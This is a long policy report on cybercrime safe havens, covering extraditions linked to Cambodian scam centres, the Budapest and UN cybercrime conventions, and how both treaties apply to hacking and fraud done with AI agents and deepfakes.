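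Two more suspects were transferred to China after Chen, Li Xiong on 1 April and Liu Ren on 17 June, according to CCTV's *柬埔寨太子集团头目陈志押解现场画面公开* (2026). Li is a former chairman of Huione Group, the parent of Huione Pay. Liu allegedly ran gambling websites that aggressively sought Chinese customers, according to Zhang's *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (2026).

Russian hackers protect themselves by sparing Russian victims. The bosses of the scam centres were less careful to avoid Chinese victims, and China had enough leverage over Cambodia to make it act. But the suspects Cambodia sent to China were all Chinese, which gave China a strong claim to them under any system of law. A request for a Cambodian-born tycoon would better test whether Cambodia will hand over anyone a powerful country asks for.

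China's role also worries some governments. Asia Times cites the suggestion that China uses scam centres as a pretext to expand its security presence in the region. A neighbouring country that accepts Chinese help against the centres may find it harder to extradite suspects to the United States.

### A launderer in the Netherlands

American prosecutors have had more success with people who move the money. On 23 October 2026 Zheng Zhao, a 44-year-old Chinese citizen, appeared in court in California after the Netherlands extradited him. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to launder money for scam centres in Cambodia. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026) says prosecutors have identified 174 American victims.

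The money allegedly passed through several countries with working courts. Victims paid into American bank accounts, some in the names of shell companies. Members of the group sent more than $36.9 million from these accounts to a single account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. Zhao and others then had the bank convert the money into Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and send it to a wallet in Cambodia. The total comes to about $212,000 for each identified victim, though some of the money may have come from victims investigators haven't found.

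Zhao is the ninth person to face charges in the case, and the other eight have pleaded guilty, according to Greig (2026), in *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds*. Of those eight, ShengSheng He received 51 months in prison and Jingliang Su received 46. Several of the group had travelled back and forth between the United States and Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, which gave American police a chance to arrest them without requesting Cambodia's help.

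Zhao was extradited from the Netherlands, which has an extradition treaty with the United States and where his Chinese citizenship was no obstacle. His case therefore does not show, as a Justice Department official said it did, that American law enforcement can find scammers wherever they are. Most of the money went to scam-centre leaders in the Cambodian city of Sihanoukville, but all nine defendants have faced charges of money laundering, not of running a centre.

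Singapore has faced the same limit. Singapore Police Force (2026) reports that in October 2025 officers seized or froze more than S$150 million in assets linked to Chen and his associates but made no arrests, because the suspects were abroad. Police later arrested three Singaporeans in the money-laundering investigation.

Arresting launderers is still worthwhile. A scam centre can replace a worker within days but may need much longer to find someone who can open company accounts and persuade a bank to convert millions of dollars.

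### Raids and the people inside

Raids can free thousands of people. In February 2025, scam operations on the Thai–Myanmar border released some 7,000 in just over two weeks. Asia Times compares this with an estimated 120,000 victims held in Myanmar. If that estimate is right, about 94% remained. Thailand also cut off electricity, internet access and fuel to compounds across the border.

According to the *New York Times*, Thailand bombed scam compounds in Cambodia in December 2025. The two countries were fighting over their border at the time, so the bombing was more a military action than law enforcement.

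In the spring of 2026, Cambodia said it hoped to close all its online scam centres by the end of April (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Cambodia*). The crackdown closed enough centres to leave many workers without shelter or a way home, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many stayed closed. A review by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI, 2026) cites a workforce of at least 300,000 for the first half of the year, but that estimate predates most of the crackdown.

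Convictions of leaders are rare by comparison. OHCHR singles out a Chinese court in Wenzhou that sentenced 28 people in September 2025 over scam operations in Kokang, on Myanmar's border with China, but finds that the region as a whole prosecutes too few of the people behind the trafficking. Caixin Global (2026) reports that recruitment adverts for compounds linked to Chen's network were still appearing online two months after his indictment.

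Police who raid a scam centre find workers who have defrauded people but may also be victims of trafficking. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) considers anyone deceived or forced into the work a trafficking victim, even if they agreed to take the job. Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficked people for offences they committed because they were trafficked. The trafficking convention of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) includes this principle, but governments need only consider applying it, in appropriate cases and subject to their own laws.

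To separate trafficked workers from willing scammers, police have to interview each worker to find out who recruited them, whether they could leave and what happened if they refused. A force that has just detained several thousand people is unlikely to do this well, and a government that wants them gone has little reason to try. It is quicker to treat everyone as a foreigner without a valid visa, but this can punish trafficked workers with detention and deportation, and it lets willing scammers go home without a trial.

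Workers who are not deported may be no better off. Mark Taylor, a trafficking consultant interviewed for OPB's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026), says that Cambodia has dealt with only half the problem. Tens of thousands of migrants who were lured into the industry are now at risk of being trafficked again, because workers with no passport, money or place to sleep are easy to recruit for the next centre.

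Mass deportation also makes the bosses harder to convict. Workers can identify the managers who gave the orders and explain how the fraud worked, but few leave with much proof. One former worker at a Cambodian compound managed to save a single piece of evidence on his phone. If Cambodia sends these workers home before anyone takes their statements, a prosecutor may later have to request their testimony from dozens of countries.

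## What does the Budapest Convention oblige states to do, and has it worked?

A prosecutor who needs statements from former scam workers in dozens of countries would find it easiest to send every request under one treaty. The Budapest Convention, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), is the closest to such a treaty now in force. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Countries outside the Council can join the convention if all existing parties agree to invite them.

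The convention has 82 parties, including Papua New Guinea, whose accession is covered in the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). Another 15 countries had signed it or been invited to join as of the end of June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). Five of the top eight countries in the World Cybercrime Index are parties. The other three are Russia, China and North Korea.

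Each party to the Budapest Convention agrees to criminalize certain acts, give its police certain powers, and help other parties with their cases. The first two commitments are fairly firm, but the commitment to help has many exceptions, and those exceptions matter most for safe havens.

### Crimes and police powers

Articles 2 to 11 list the acts that every party must make a crime, including entering a computer without permission, intercepting private data, damaging data, seriously hindering a computer system, and using a computer for forgery or fraud. Extortion isn't on the list, but a ransomware gang that breaks into a company's computers and locks its files has committed several of these offences before it asks for money. The articles define offences by the act committed, so using AI doesn't exempt anyone.

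Article 6 requires parties to make it a crime to sell a stolen password, or a program designed mainly for hacking, if the seller intends it to be used for hacking. A party may opt out of much of this article, but not the ban on selling passwords. The article excludes authorised testing of computer systems.

These rules address the lack of cybercrime laws that let the ILOVEYOU suspect go free in the Philippines. Missing laws now rarely block an extradition, but the convention is only partly responsible, since 177 countries had reformed their laws by the time of D'Urso's study, more than twice the number that are parties to the convention today.

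The convention also requires each party to let its police search computers, copy what they find, and order people to hand over data or preserve it for up to 90 days. For serious offences, police must be able to intercept messages as people send them. Domestic law must protect human rights and keep these powers proportionate. The powers apply only within the country's own territory. Under Article 19, for example, officers searching one computer may extend the search to a connected one only if it is also in their country.

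### Extradition and prosecution

Article 22 requires each party to have jurisdiction over offences on its own territory. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters' commentary on the treaty, this includes an attack from abroad on a computer inside the country. In the false invoice case, both A, where the firm was, and C, where the thief was, could therefore try him. Countries with overlapping claims should consult each other "where appropriate", but a country may decline if it thinks consultation would harm its investigation.

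Article 24 covers extradition for the treaty's own offences, but only if the maximum prison sentence is at least a year under both countries' laws. The sentence the suspect is likely to get doesn't matter. If C punishes unauthorised access with six months at most, Article 24 doesn't cover the access charge, though a fraud charge would probably qualify. Where two countries already have an extradition treaty with a different threshold, that threshold applies.

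A country that cannot extradite without a treaty may treat the convention as one, but the drafters' commentary makes clear that it doesn't have to. Extradition also remains subject to the law of the country that receives the request, so the convention doesn't override a constitutional ban on surrendering citizens or the forum bar that kept Lauri Love in Britain. Article 24 is therefore useful mainly when a government wants to extradite someone but lacks a legal basis.

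A country that refuses extradition may have to consider prosecuting the suspect itself. Article 24(6) of the Budapest Convention imposes this duty if the country refused solely because of the suspect's nationality, or because it considers that it has jurisdiction over the offence. The commentary mentions only nationality, but the treaty's text is binding. As under the UN Convention, the duty applies only if the other country asks for a prosecution, and prosecutors may treat the case like a comparable domestic one. Their government must report the outcome to the country that asked.

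Several of the earlier cases would have fallen outside this duty. Theresa May refused to extradite Gary McKinnon because of the risk to his life, which is not one of the two triggers. A lure doesn't trigger the duty either, because the police never send the suspect's government an extradition request that it could refuse. Even where the duty applies, a country whose courts are lenient with its own fraudsters may be just as lenient with those who defraud foreigners.

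### Help with evidence

The duty to help with evidence is wider than the duty to extradite because it covers any crime with electronic evidence. Police investigating a murder, for example, can use it to ask for the victim's emails. Article 25 requires parties to help "to the widest extent possible" and to accept urgent requests by email. A country that insists on dual criminality must judge it by what the suspect did, not by what each country calls the offence.

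Most requests still go through older assistance treaties, which the convention does not replace, according to the Council of Europe's *Competent authorities under the Convention*. Where two parties have no such treaty, Article 27 provides a procedure. It also lets a party refuse if it considers the offence political, or to protect its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, as under the UN Convention. The drafters wanted governments to use these grounds sparingly and never to reject whole categories of evidence, but the government receiving the request still judges its own interests and need only give reasons for refusing.

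Preserving data is easier than disclosing it, because nobody abroad sees it yet. Under Article 29, a party that receives a preservation request must have the data kept for at least 60 days. If the formal request for the data arrives in that time, the party must keep the data preserved until it decides on that request. For the treaty's own offences, a party can't insist on dual criminality at this stage.

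Article 30 helps with attackers who route their traffic through several countries. Suppose B's police preserve the server logs and find that the thief reached the server through a machine in a fifth country. B must quickly give A enough information to identify the company that carried the traffic in that country. A can then ask the fifth country to preserve its logs before they disappear, without waiting for B to answer the full request.

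Article 35 requires every party to run a contact point with trained staff, 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The contact point gives technical advice and helps preserve data, collect evidence and find suspects. Where national law doesn't let it do these things itself, it passes the request to whoever can.

Getting the data is the slow part. In a 2014 assessment, the Cybercrime Convention Committee, through which the parties review the treaty, found that replies to requests normally took between six and 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests. Data that a company has already preserved can survive the delay. But one intruder in Anthropic's report took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and someone working at that speed can attack many victims while the police wait a year for a name. Standard forms may have shortened the wait since 2014. Even so, the Council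 of Europe's web page on an addition to the treaty, *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, still describes the share of reported cybercrime that leads to a prosecution or court decision as very small.

### Article 32 and Russia's objection

Article 32 allows police in one member country to obtain data stored in another without asking the second country's government. They may read public data wherever it is stored. Under paragraph (b), they may also obtain private data if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. For example, the building firm's bookkeeper could open a mailbox stored in B and show it to officers in A. The police may not break into an account, and paragraph (b) covers only data stored in a member country.

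Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and could have joined the convention at any time before then, but it never did. Its main stated objection is that Article 32(b) breaches its sovereignty by letting foreign police collect data on Russian soil without the government's permission.

Russia's objection has some basis. If Russia joined, a Russian company could lawfully give customer records to the FBI without Moscow's consent. *Trans-Border Access to Stored Computer Data under Article 32* (2022), published by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, also describes this access as unilateral. Russia might also worry that other countries would stretch the rule. In 2012 a working group of the Council of Europe committee listed ways police were already reaching data abroad, some of which went further than the convention allows.

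But Article 32(b) is of little use against the people Russia shelters, because a ransomware boss won't consent to a search of his files. Russia refused to join the convention, but it could have joined and kept its constitutional ban on extraditing citizens, so membership alone would not have put Oleg Nefedov in a German court. It could also have turned down requests for evidence on grounds of national security. It would have had to submit some cases to its own prosecutors and report the outcomes, which could have been embarrassing.

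Russia preferred a new treaty, and RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, credits it with initiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

### When a party breaks its promises

The convention provides no court of its own, no fines and no procedure for expelling a party. If two parties disagree about what it requires, Article 45 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. They can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both agree, and a government sheltering a hacker has no reason to do so.

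The victim's country can point to a specific obligation in the convention. Unlike a country relying on general international law, it doesn't have to settle whether states have a general duty to stop hackers on their territory. A breach of the convention could also justify countermeasures, but breaches are hard to prove. A government that refuses a request for evidence on security grounds and explains why has probably done what Article 27 requires, even if the explanation is thin. A government that never replies is in a weaker legal position, although it can still claim a backlog.

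In practice, compliance depends on peer pressure among the parties. The Cybercrime Convention Committee sends them questionnaires about how they apply particular articles, then publishes assessments with recommendations. At its June 2026 meeting, the committee was following up its assessment of the search powers in Article 19. Some parties had not answered in full, and the committee encouraged them to do so by the end of the month.

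The committee is short of money even for this mild supervision. It relies on voluntary contributions because the Council of Europe's ordinary budget doesn't cover its work. According to the Council of Europe, the project that pays for the committee's activities will run out of funds by January 2027.

### The Second Protocol

The parties have tried to speed up assistance mainly through a supplementary treaty, the Second Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. At present, police in country A must go through both countries' central authorities to find out who rented a server in country B. Under Article 7 of the protocol, A's authorities could send an order for the customer's details directly to the hosting company. Under Article 6, they could also directly contact companies that register website addresses.

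Connection records would still go through both governments, but faster. Article 8 requires a party to give effect to another party's order for customer details or traffic data, the records of which machine contacted which and when. In an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life, Article 9 lets the contact points obtain stored data without a formal assistance request. Other articles cover joint investigation teams and testimony by video, according to Lexaris' *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. A scam worker sent home by Cambodia could then testify in a foreign trial without travelling, if both his country and the court's had ratified the protocol.

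Countries can't use the protocol's measures yet because it needs five ratifications to take effect. In the autumn of 2026, the Council of Europe counted four among the 52 countries that had signed. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, according to eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, followed by Hungary in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April. A fifth ratification would bring the protocol into force, but only among the countries that had ratified it. The United States, where many of the largest internet companies are based, has signed but not ratified.

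The committee has already approved model forms for the new orders. The protocol's safeguards for personal data may partly explain why ratification is slow, since a country may need new laws before its companies can answer foreign police directly. The new tools would help police find out that the thief lives in C, but they don't cover arrest or extradition, so police would still have to make the same request to C's government.

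### Did attacks fall after countries joined?

*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) is the best attempt to measure the convention's effect. It studies distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a computer with traffic, usually from many machines at once, so that real users can't reach it. The data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The convention was in force in 23 of those countries during that period.

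For each country and day, the researchers divided the number of addresses under attack by the number of computers connected to the internet. They then compared how this rate changed after countries began to apply the convention with how it changed in countries that stayed outside it. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, days when attacks rose everywhere, and factors such as income, unemployment and new domestic cybercrime laws.

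They estimated that the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. For countries that accepted it without reservations, the fall was as much as 68.7%, according to a summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works. The gap between members and non-members also grew with time. These are their estimates for each year after a country began to apply the convention, converted from logarithms to percentages:

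| Year under the convention | Attacks compared with non-members |
|---|---|
| First | 19% lower |
| Second | 24% lower |
| Third | 38% lower |
| Fourth | 67% lower |

Only the earliest members had reached a fourth year by 2008, so the last figure is based on few countries. A separate test compared attacks in 2004–05 and 2007–08 on countries where the convention came into force in 2006. Attacks on these countries fell by about 44% relative to non-members.

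Some of the fall was probably displacement, since HKUST reports that attacks on non-members rose as attackers moved away from members. Consistent with this, non-members whose networks had more links to member countries suffered more attacks, while members with such links suffered fewer.

Displacement also makes the convention look more effective than it was. Suppose a member and a non-member each suffer 100 attacks a day, and then attackers shift ten of them from the member to the non-member. The member now suffers 18% fewer attacks than the non-member (90 against 110), although the total hasn't changed. When Hui and colleagues looked only at the 23 countries that joined, each at different times, they still found that attacks fell by about 16%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because countries that had yet to join could have received some of the displaced attacks.

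The timing also casts doubt on whether the convention caused the fall in attacks. In 2004, when the convention first took effect, attacks on its members were about 28% higher than the model would otherwise predict. In 2005 there was no clear difference, and the fall began in 2006. Police may have needed two years to learn to use the new tools, or the first countries to join may have done so because they were under heavy attack, and the attacks would have subsided anyway.

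Twelve of the 23 countries had joined with reservations, and attacks on them did not fall. One reservation, which lets a country refuse to preserve data for another country if the conduct isn't a crime in both, was associated with more attacks. The researchers concluded that attackers worry about international cooperation and exploit its gaps. This is hard to accept as it stands, because Article 29 allows that reservation only for offences outside the treaty's own list, and the list includes flooding a computer until it stops working. The reservation should therefore have made no legal difference to these cases. Attackers may have misunderstood it, but it seems more likely that governments that made reservations were less eager to cooperate in general.

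At least some hackers did think about borders, according to posts the researchers collected from a hacker forum. One advised others to route attacks through a country that doesn't cooperate with the victim's, so that police could never get the records. Another, in Eastern Europe, asked whether anyone had made money by threatening businesses with such attacks, since the laws where he lived were lax. But many of the posters knew little about the law. One believed that China executes people for hacking, and several argued about whether these attacks were legal in Poland. Such people are unlikely to have followed which countries ratified a treaty, though they may have noticed when someone they knew got arrested.

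The study has a more basic limit as evidence about safe havens, because it counts victims in each country, not attackers. It can show that joining the convention made a country a less attractive target, but not that hackers living there stopped. An earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, Wang and Kim's *Cyber Attacks* (2009), looked at where attacks came from. It covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining reduced the attacks coming from a country by 16% to 25%. This is still an imperfect measure of hacking by people living there, because a criminal in one country can attack from hijacked computers in another.

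Both datasets end before ransomware gangs could collect large payments in cryptocurrency and long before AI agents were available. A slightly higher chance of a police visit may stop a teenager who floods websites with traffic for fun, but a gang that earns millions has more reason to carry on and can afford to move to another country. It has fewer countries to choose from than it would have had in 2008, because the convention now has more than three times as many parties, but it can still go to Russia.

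## What does the UN Convention against Cybercrime add?

Russia, China, North Korea and Cambodia have not joined the Budapest Convention, but all four have signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime. If they ratify it, they will share a cybercrime treaty with many of the countries whose citizens their hackers and scammers steal from. In the preamble, the parties say they are determined to "deny safe havens" to cybercriminals, but the articles still leave a state many lawful ways to protect a suspect.

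### A Russian proposal with Budapest's wording

Russia lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN cybercrime treaty at a UN crime congress in Brazil in 2010. In July 2016 it presented a draft to the heads of foreign security services at a forum in St Petersburg, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. In December 2019 it won a General Assembly resolution to start negotiations. More countries voted against or abstained than voted in favour, as the Lowy Institute points out, but abstentions don't count against a resolution.

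Russia sponsored the treaty even though it shelters hackers. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, argues in Just Security that Russia cared less about hackers than about controlling information. Since 2000 it has promoted what it calls international information security, under which each government decides what information its citizens should see. It wanted the UN treaty to cover crimes such as "extremism-related offences" and incitement to subversive activities.

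Seger also dismisses Russia's stated reason for rejecting the Budapest Convention, the rule in Article 32 on obtaining data stored abroad. G8 ministers, including Russia's, had agreed on that provision in Moscow in 1999. This is a good argument, though Russia could have changed its mind, and Seger worked for years on the treaty that Russia was attacking.

Russia got a treaty, but a coalition of democracies, most of them aligned with the Budapest Convention, insisted on a narrower text than Russia had drafted. The coalition copied most of the crimes, police powers and rules on cooperation from Budapest. Iran, with Russia's support, tried and failed to have the human rights safeguards voted out. Russia also objected to the word "cybercrime", although it had used the word in its own 2016 draft. The compromise was a 33-word title that also mentions "information and communications technology systems".

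### Where the two treaties differ

The table compares the rules that matter most for safe havens.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Council of Europe members, and others if the existing parties agree | Any state |
| Crimes for which states help with electronic evidence | Any crime | The treaty's own offences, and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
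| Police may obtain private data abroad if someone entitled to disclose it agrees | Yes, between parties | No such rule |
| Duty to consider a trial after refusing extradition | If the reason was nationality, or the state's own claim to the case | Only if the reason was nationality |
| Disputes that talks don't settle | Arbitration or a court only if both sides agree | Either side can start arbitration and later go to the International Court of Justice, unless one has opted out |

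The UN Convention requires countries to help each other with evidence for far more crimes than the treaty defines, though not quite as many as the Budapest Convention covers. It mainly expands the number of governments that could request such help. Signatories outside the Budapest Convention include India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, and Seger expects the treaty to be useful mainly for cooperation with and among countries like these.

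The UN Convention also covers some crimes that the Budapest Convention doesn't, such as laundering the proceeds of cybercrime, grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent. Its chapter on police powers includes rules for confiscating criminals' money, even after they have converted it into other property. Governments can't use bank secrecy as a reason to refuse a request for evidence, so investigators may find it easier to follow money from a scam centre.

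The UN convention omits the faster tools in the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, such as orders sent directly to a foreign hosting company. But its Article 40 allows witnesses to testify by video if both governments agree.

### What a haven would have to do

Article 37, on extradition, covers only offences defined in the convention and makes extradition subject to the law of the country that receives the request. Russia could therefore ratify the convention and keep its constitutional ban on extraditing citizens. It would have to tell the requesting party why it refused, unless its own law or its international obligations prevented that.

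A country that extradites only under a treaty may treat the convention as one, and must tell the UN whether it will. Azerbaijan has said it will. Vietnam will too, but only with countries that do the same. Cambodia and the United States have no extradition treaty. If both joined the convention, Cambodia could use it to send a suspect like Chen Zhi to the United States, but it wouldn't have to.

The duty to consider a trial at home is more demanding. If Russia refused to extradite a ransomware boss to Germany because he was Russian, Germany could ask Russia to prosecute him. Russia would then have to give its courts jurisdiction, if they lacked it, and submit the case to its prosecutors "without undue delay".

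Russia has already accepted almost the same duty in the UN's 2000 convention against transnational organized crime, which applies to serious crimes by groups of three or more. The new treaty would extend it to people who work alone. That extension may become more important if AI agents let one person do the work of a gang, but it changes little for established gangs.

Russia could also avoid the duty by giving another reason for refusing extradition, such as that the evidence was too thin or that Germany was persecuting the man for his political opinions. It could even say that its own courts had jurisdiction, a reason that would not free it from the duty under the Budapest Convention.

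Requests for evidence are just as easy to refuse. A government may refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security, or if its own law would forbid the same step in a domestic case. Before refusing, it must discuss with the other country whether it could help under certain conditions. It must act on requests "as soon as possible", but the treaty sets no deadline.

The articles are better suited to a country that wants to help but can't. They require it to name an authority to receive requests and to keep trained staff available around the clock, and they encourage richer countries to pay for training and equipment. A prosecutor who has never sent a request abroad would at least know whom to contact. But no clause forces an unwilling government to surrender a suspect, and the strongest duty to try one requires only that the government send the case to its prosecutors.

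### Could a court enforce these duties?

Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that Russia may have exposed itself to a case at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to Article 63. A government that believed Russia was breaking its duties to cooperate or prosecute would first have to negotiate. If that failed, it could ask for arbitration, and if the two sides couldn't organise it within six months, the government could go to the court. Ukraine used a similar clause in a treaty on terrorist financing to sue Russia. In 2024 the court rejected most of Ukraine's claims under that treaty, but found that Russia had failed to investigate suspects Ukraine had reported.

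That precedent is encouraging for victims' countries, because they would usually allege a failure to investigate. But a state can opt out of this part of Article 63 when it joins, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* shows that all three countries that have ratified the convention opted out of the court's jurisdiction. According to Meduza, a Russian bill to ratify the convention is due in parliament by the end of 2026 and will include reservations, but in August nobody outside the government knew what they would be.

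Russia might not opt out. It accepted similar clauses in the UN treaties on organised crime and corruption, and a state that opts out can't use the clause against others. But those earlier clauses weaken the argument that Article 63 opens a new route to the court, since the organised crime treaty already offered one against Russian gangs and no government has used it over a cyberattack.

A case against Russia for attacks by its own intelligence officers would be even harder. The chair of the negotiations stressed that the treaty is meant to prohibit conduct by individuals, not to regulate states, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

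### Who has joined

Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the convention at the Hanoi ceremony in October 2025, one of the best opening totals for a UN treaty in a decade, according to the United Nations. In late July 2026, the United Nations Treaty Collection listed 79 signatories and three parties. The Dutch government's register, Overheid.nl, recorded 16 more signatures by the end of September, for a total of 95. Propp counted 96 in December.

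Ratification has been much slower. Qatar ratified the convention in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April, but no other country has done so since. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. At the pace of the first 13 months, it would take effect in about 2040, though some countries, such as Germany and Canada, signed only in mid-2026 and their parliaments have had little time to act. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and accede after that.

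Russia, China, Cambodia and North Korea all signed on the first day. A Russian prosecutor, Mikhail Vinogradov, said in October 2026 that Russia was completing the domestic procedures needed to ratify, according to *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. Neither Myanmar, where many scam centres operate, nor Ethiopia, where the amateur who broke into 14 companies is believed to live, had signed by the end of September.

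The United States chose not to sign the convention in Hanoi, as The Record reported in *US declines to join more than 70 countries*, and still hasn't signed. One American critic, the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the treaty could help governments suppress dissent and wants the United States to promote the Budapest Convention instead (FDD, 2025). Even if Russia and Cambodia ratify the convention, American prosecutors can't use it against either country until the United States joins.

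### Deadlock in Vienna

Negotiators met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 to draft rules of procedure for the conference of parties, which will review how countries apply the convention. They didn't settle the rules because they couldn't agree on how far to admit campaign groups, companies and academics. Ian Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that the EU, Japan and several Latin American countries wanted broad access. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Egypt, which represented the African Group, wanted much stricter vetting. On the last day, the African Group rejected the chair's final compromise.

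The United States didn't take part. The UN was so short of money that Vietnam had to help pay for the interpreters. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, told delegates that cybercriminals were "very happy with the result".

The failure has done little practical harm so far, because the conference has up to a year after the treaty takes effect to meet. But the dispute matters for havens because some proposals would restrict what observers may say about particular countries, as Anjum and Abdalla describe in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026). Under such a rule, a researcher with evidence that Russia was protecting a ransomware gang might be allowed to attend but not to mention Russia. The next formal session is in January 2027.

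### Could governments use it against their critics?

Human rights groups fear that governments will use the convention to pursue journalists and political opponents abroad. The convention's defenders reply that any country can refuse to help with such a case and that every party must protect human rights. A hypothetical request shows how far each side is right.

Suppose a blogger calls the president of country P a thief, and P punishes insults to the president with up to five years in prison. The maximum sentence makes the insult a "serious crime" under the convention, although it has nothing to do with hacking. P then asks country Q, where the blogger's email is stored, for his messages.

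Q can refuse because insulting a president isn't a crime there. It can also refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that P wants to punish the blogger for his political opinions. Article 24 requires Q to apply its usual safeguards when it uses its police powers for another country, so P can't use a request to get around Q's courts. The defenders are right if Q is a democracy with careful officials.

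But the officials have to notice what the case is about. P could describe the blogger as a fraudster, and an office handling hundreds of requests may not check. P can also require Q to keep the request confidential, unless confidentiality would make the request impossible to carry out, so the blogger may never get a chance to object.

If Q's government dislikes critics as much as P's does, the right to refuse won't protect anyone. Article 6 requires both countries to respect their obligations under human rights law, but those obligations depend partly on which other treaties they have joined. The convention creates no body the blogger could complain to. Two such governments could already help each other, but the convention gives them a legal basis, a permanent line of contact and a duty to equip their police with the necessary powers.

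The safeguards on those powers are also weaker than they appear. Article 24 mentions independent review and an effective remedy, but only "as appropriate" and under each country's own law. According to Digital Watch's *Comparative analysis*, campaigners object that protection will therefore vary widely between countries, and some have made a similar complaint about the Budapest Convention. The Budapest safeguards name specific human rights treaties, while the UN safeguards refer to human rights law in general but add the right to a remedy. The two treaties differ more in membership than in this wording. North Korea, for example, could join the UN treaty and decide for itself what counts as independent review.

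P would find it harder to have the blogger himself extradited. Insulting a president isn't one of the treaty's own offences, so the extradition article doesn't cover it. P could accuse him of hacking instead, perhaps citing leaked files he had published, and Q's courts would have to judge whether the charge was genuine.

Russia's planned supplementary protocol could remove some of this protection. Its draft would add crimes such as extremism and offences concerning historical content, and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. It would also add online undercover operations. The EU, Britain and Norway want proof of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences. At least 60 countries must be parties to the convention before they can consider adopting a protocol, which would bind only those that joined it.

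## Do the treaties cover crimes committed with AI?

Neither the Budapest Convention nor the UN Convention mentions artificial intelligence, but both cover most of what criminals do with it. Their offence articles describe what a person does to a computer, data or someone else's property, and rarely mention the tool. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime*, the drafters chose technology-neutral language so that the offences would also apply to future technologies.

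This approach has already worked for mobile phones. The Budapest Convention defines a "computer system" as a device, or a group of connected devices, that processes data automatically by following a program. After mobile phones began to do this, the parties agreed in 2006 that the definition covered them, so nobody had to amend the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the notion of “computer system”* records that understanding. The same definition covers a rented server that runs an AI agent.

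### Break-ins and ransomware

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention and Article 7 of the UN Convention make it a crime to access any part of a computer system intentionally and without right. A person who tells an AI agent to break into a company's systems commits this crime if the agent succeeds, just as if he had used an ordinary hacking program. The amateur in Addis Ababa gave vague instructions, but he kept going while the agents broke into one company after another, so a court would have little trouble finding that he intended the break-ins.

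The treaties cover failed attacks less well. The Budapest Convention requires countries to punish attempts at several offences, but not illegal access, and the UN Convention lets each country decide whether to punish attempts. This mattered less when every attempt took a skilled person's time, but the operator of the retail campaign could launch more than a hundred with little effort. In a country that does only what the treaties require, attacks that fail to gain access might not be crimes.

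Ransomware falls under the articles on damaging data and hindering computer systems (4 and 5 in the Budapest Convention, 9 and 10 in the UN Convention). Encrypting a company's files counts even if the attacker deletes nothing, because the articles also cover altering data or making it unavailable to its owner. The articles apply whether a person or a model wrote the code. Someone who asks a model to write ransomware, intending to use it, may commit a crime before any attack, because both treaties also cover producing a program designed mainly for such offences. Countries can opt out of that rule.

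### The fake video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All were fakes, which the police believed the fraudsters had made in advance from publicly available recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts before checking with head office.

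Arup later said that nobody had compromised its systems. That rules out illegal access and the offences involving damage to data or systems, and leaves fraud and perhaps forgery.

Article 8 of the Budapest Convention covers causing someone, with dishonest intent, to lose property by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data, or by interfering with how a computer system works. The article fills an old gap in many countries' laws, where fraud meant deceiving a human being, so a thief who fed false figures into a bank's computer had arguably not committed fraud.

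The Arup fraudsters instead deceived an employee, who then used the bank's systems as intended. They didn't tamper with the computers. A prosecutor could argue that sending fake video into a call counts as entering computer data and that this data caused the loss, and the wording of Article 8 allows this reading. But the Council of Europe's commentary describes the offence as improper manipulation of data processing that directly causes the loss. At Arup, the loss depended on the employee's decision.

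Article 7, on forgery, fits part of the case. It covers creating false data so that someone will act on it "for legal purposes" as if it were genuine. The message in the chief financial officer's name comes close, because its sender used a false identity to obtain a payment. The call fits less well, because the drafters had in mind an electronic equivalent of forged documents.

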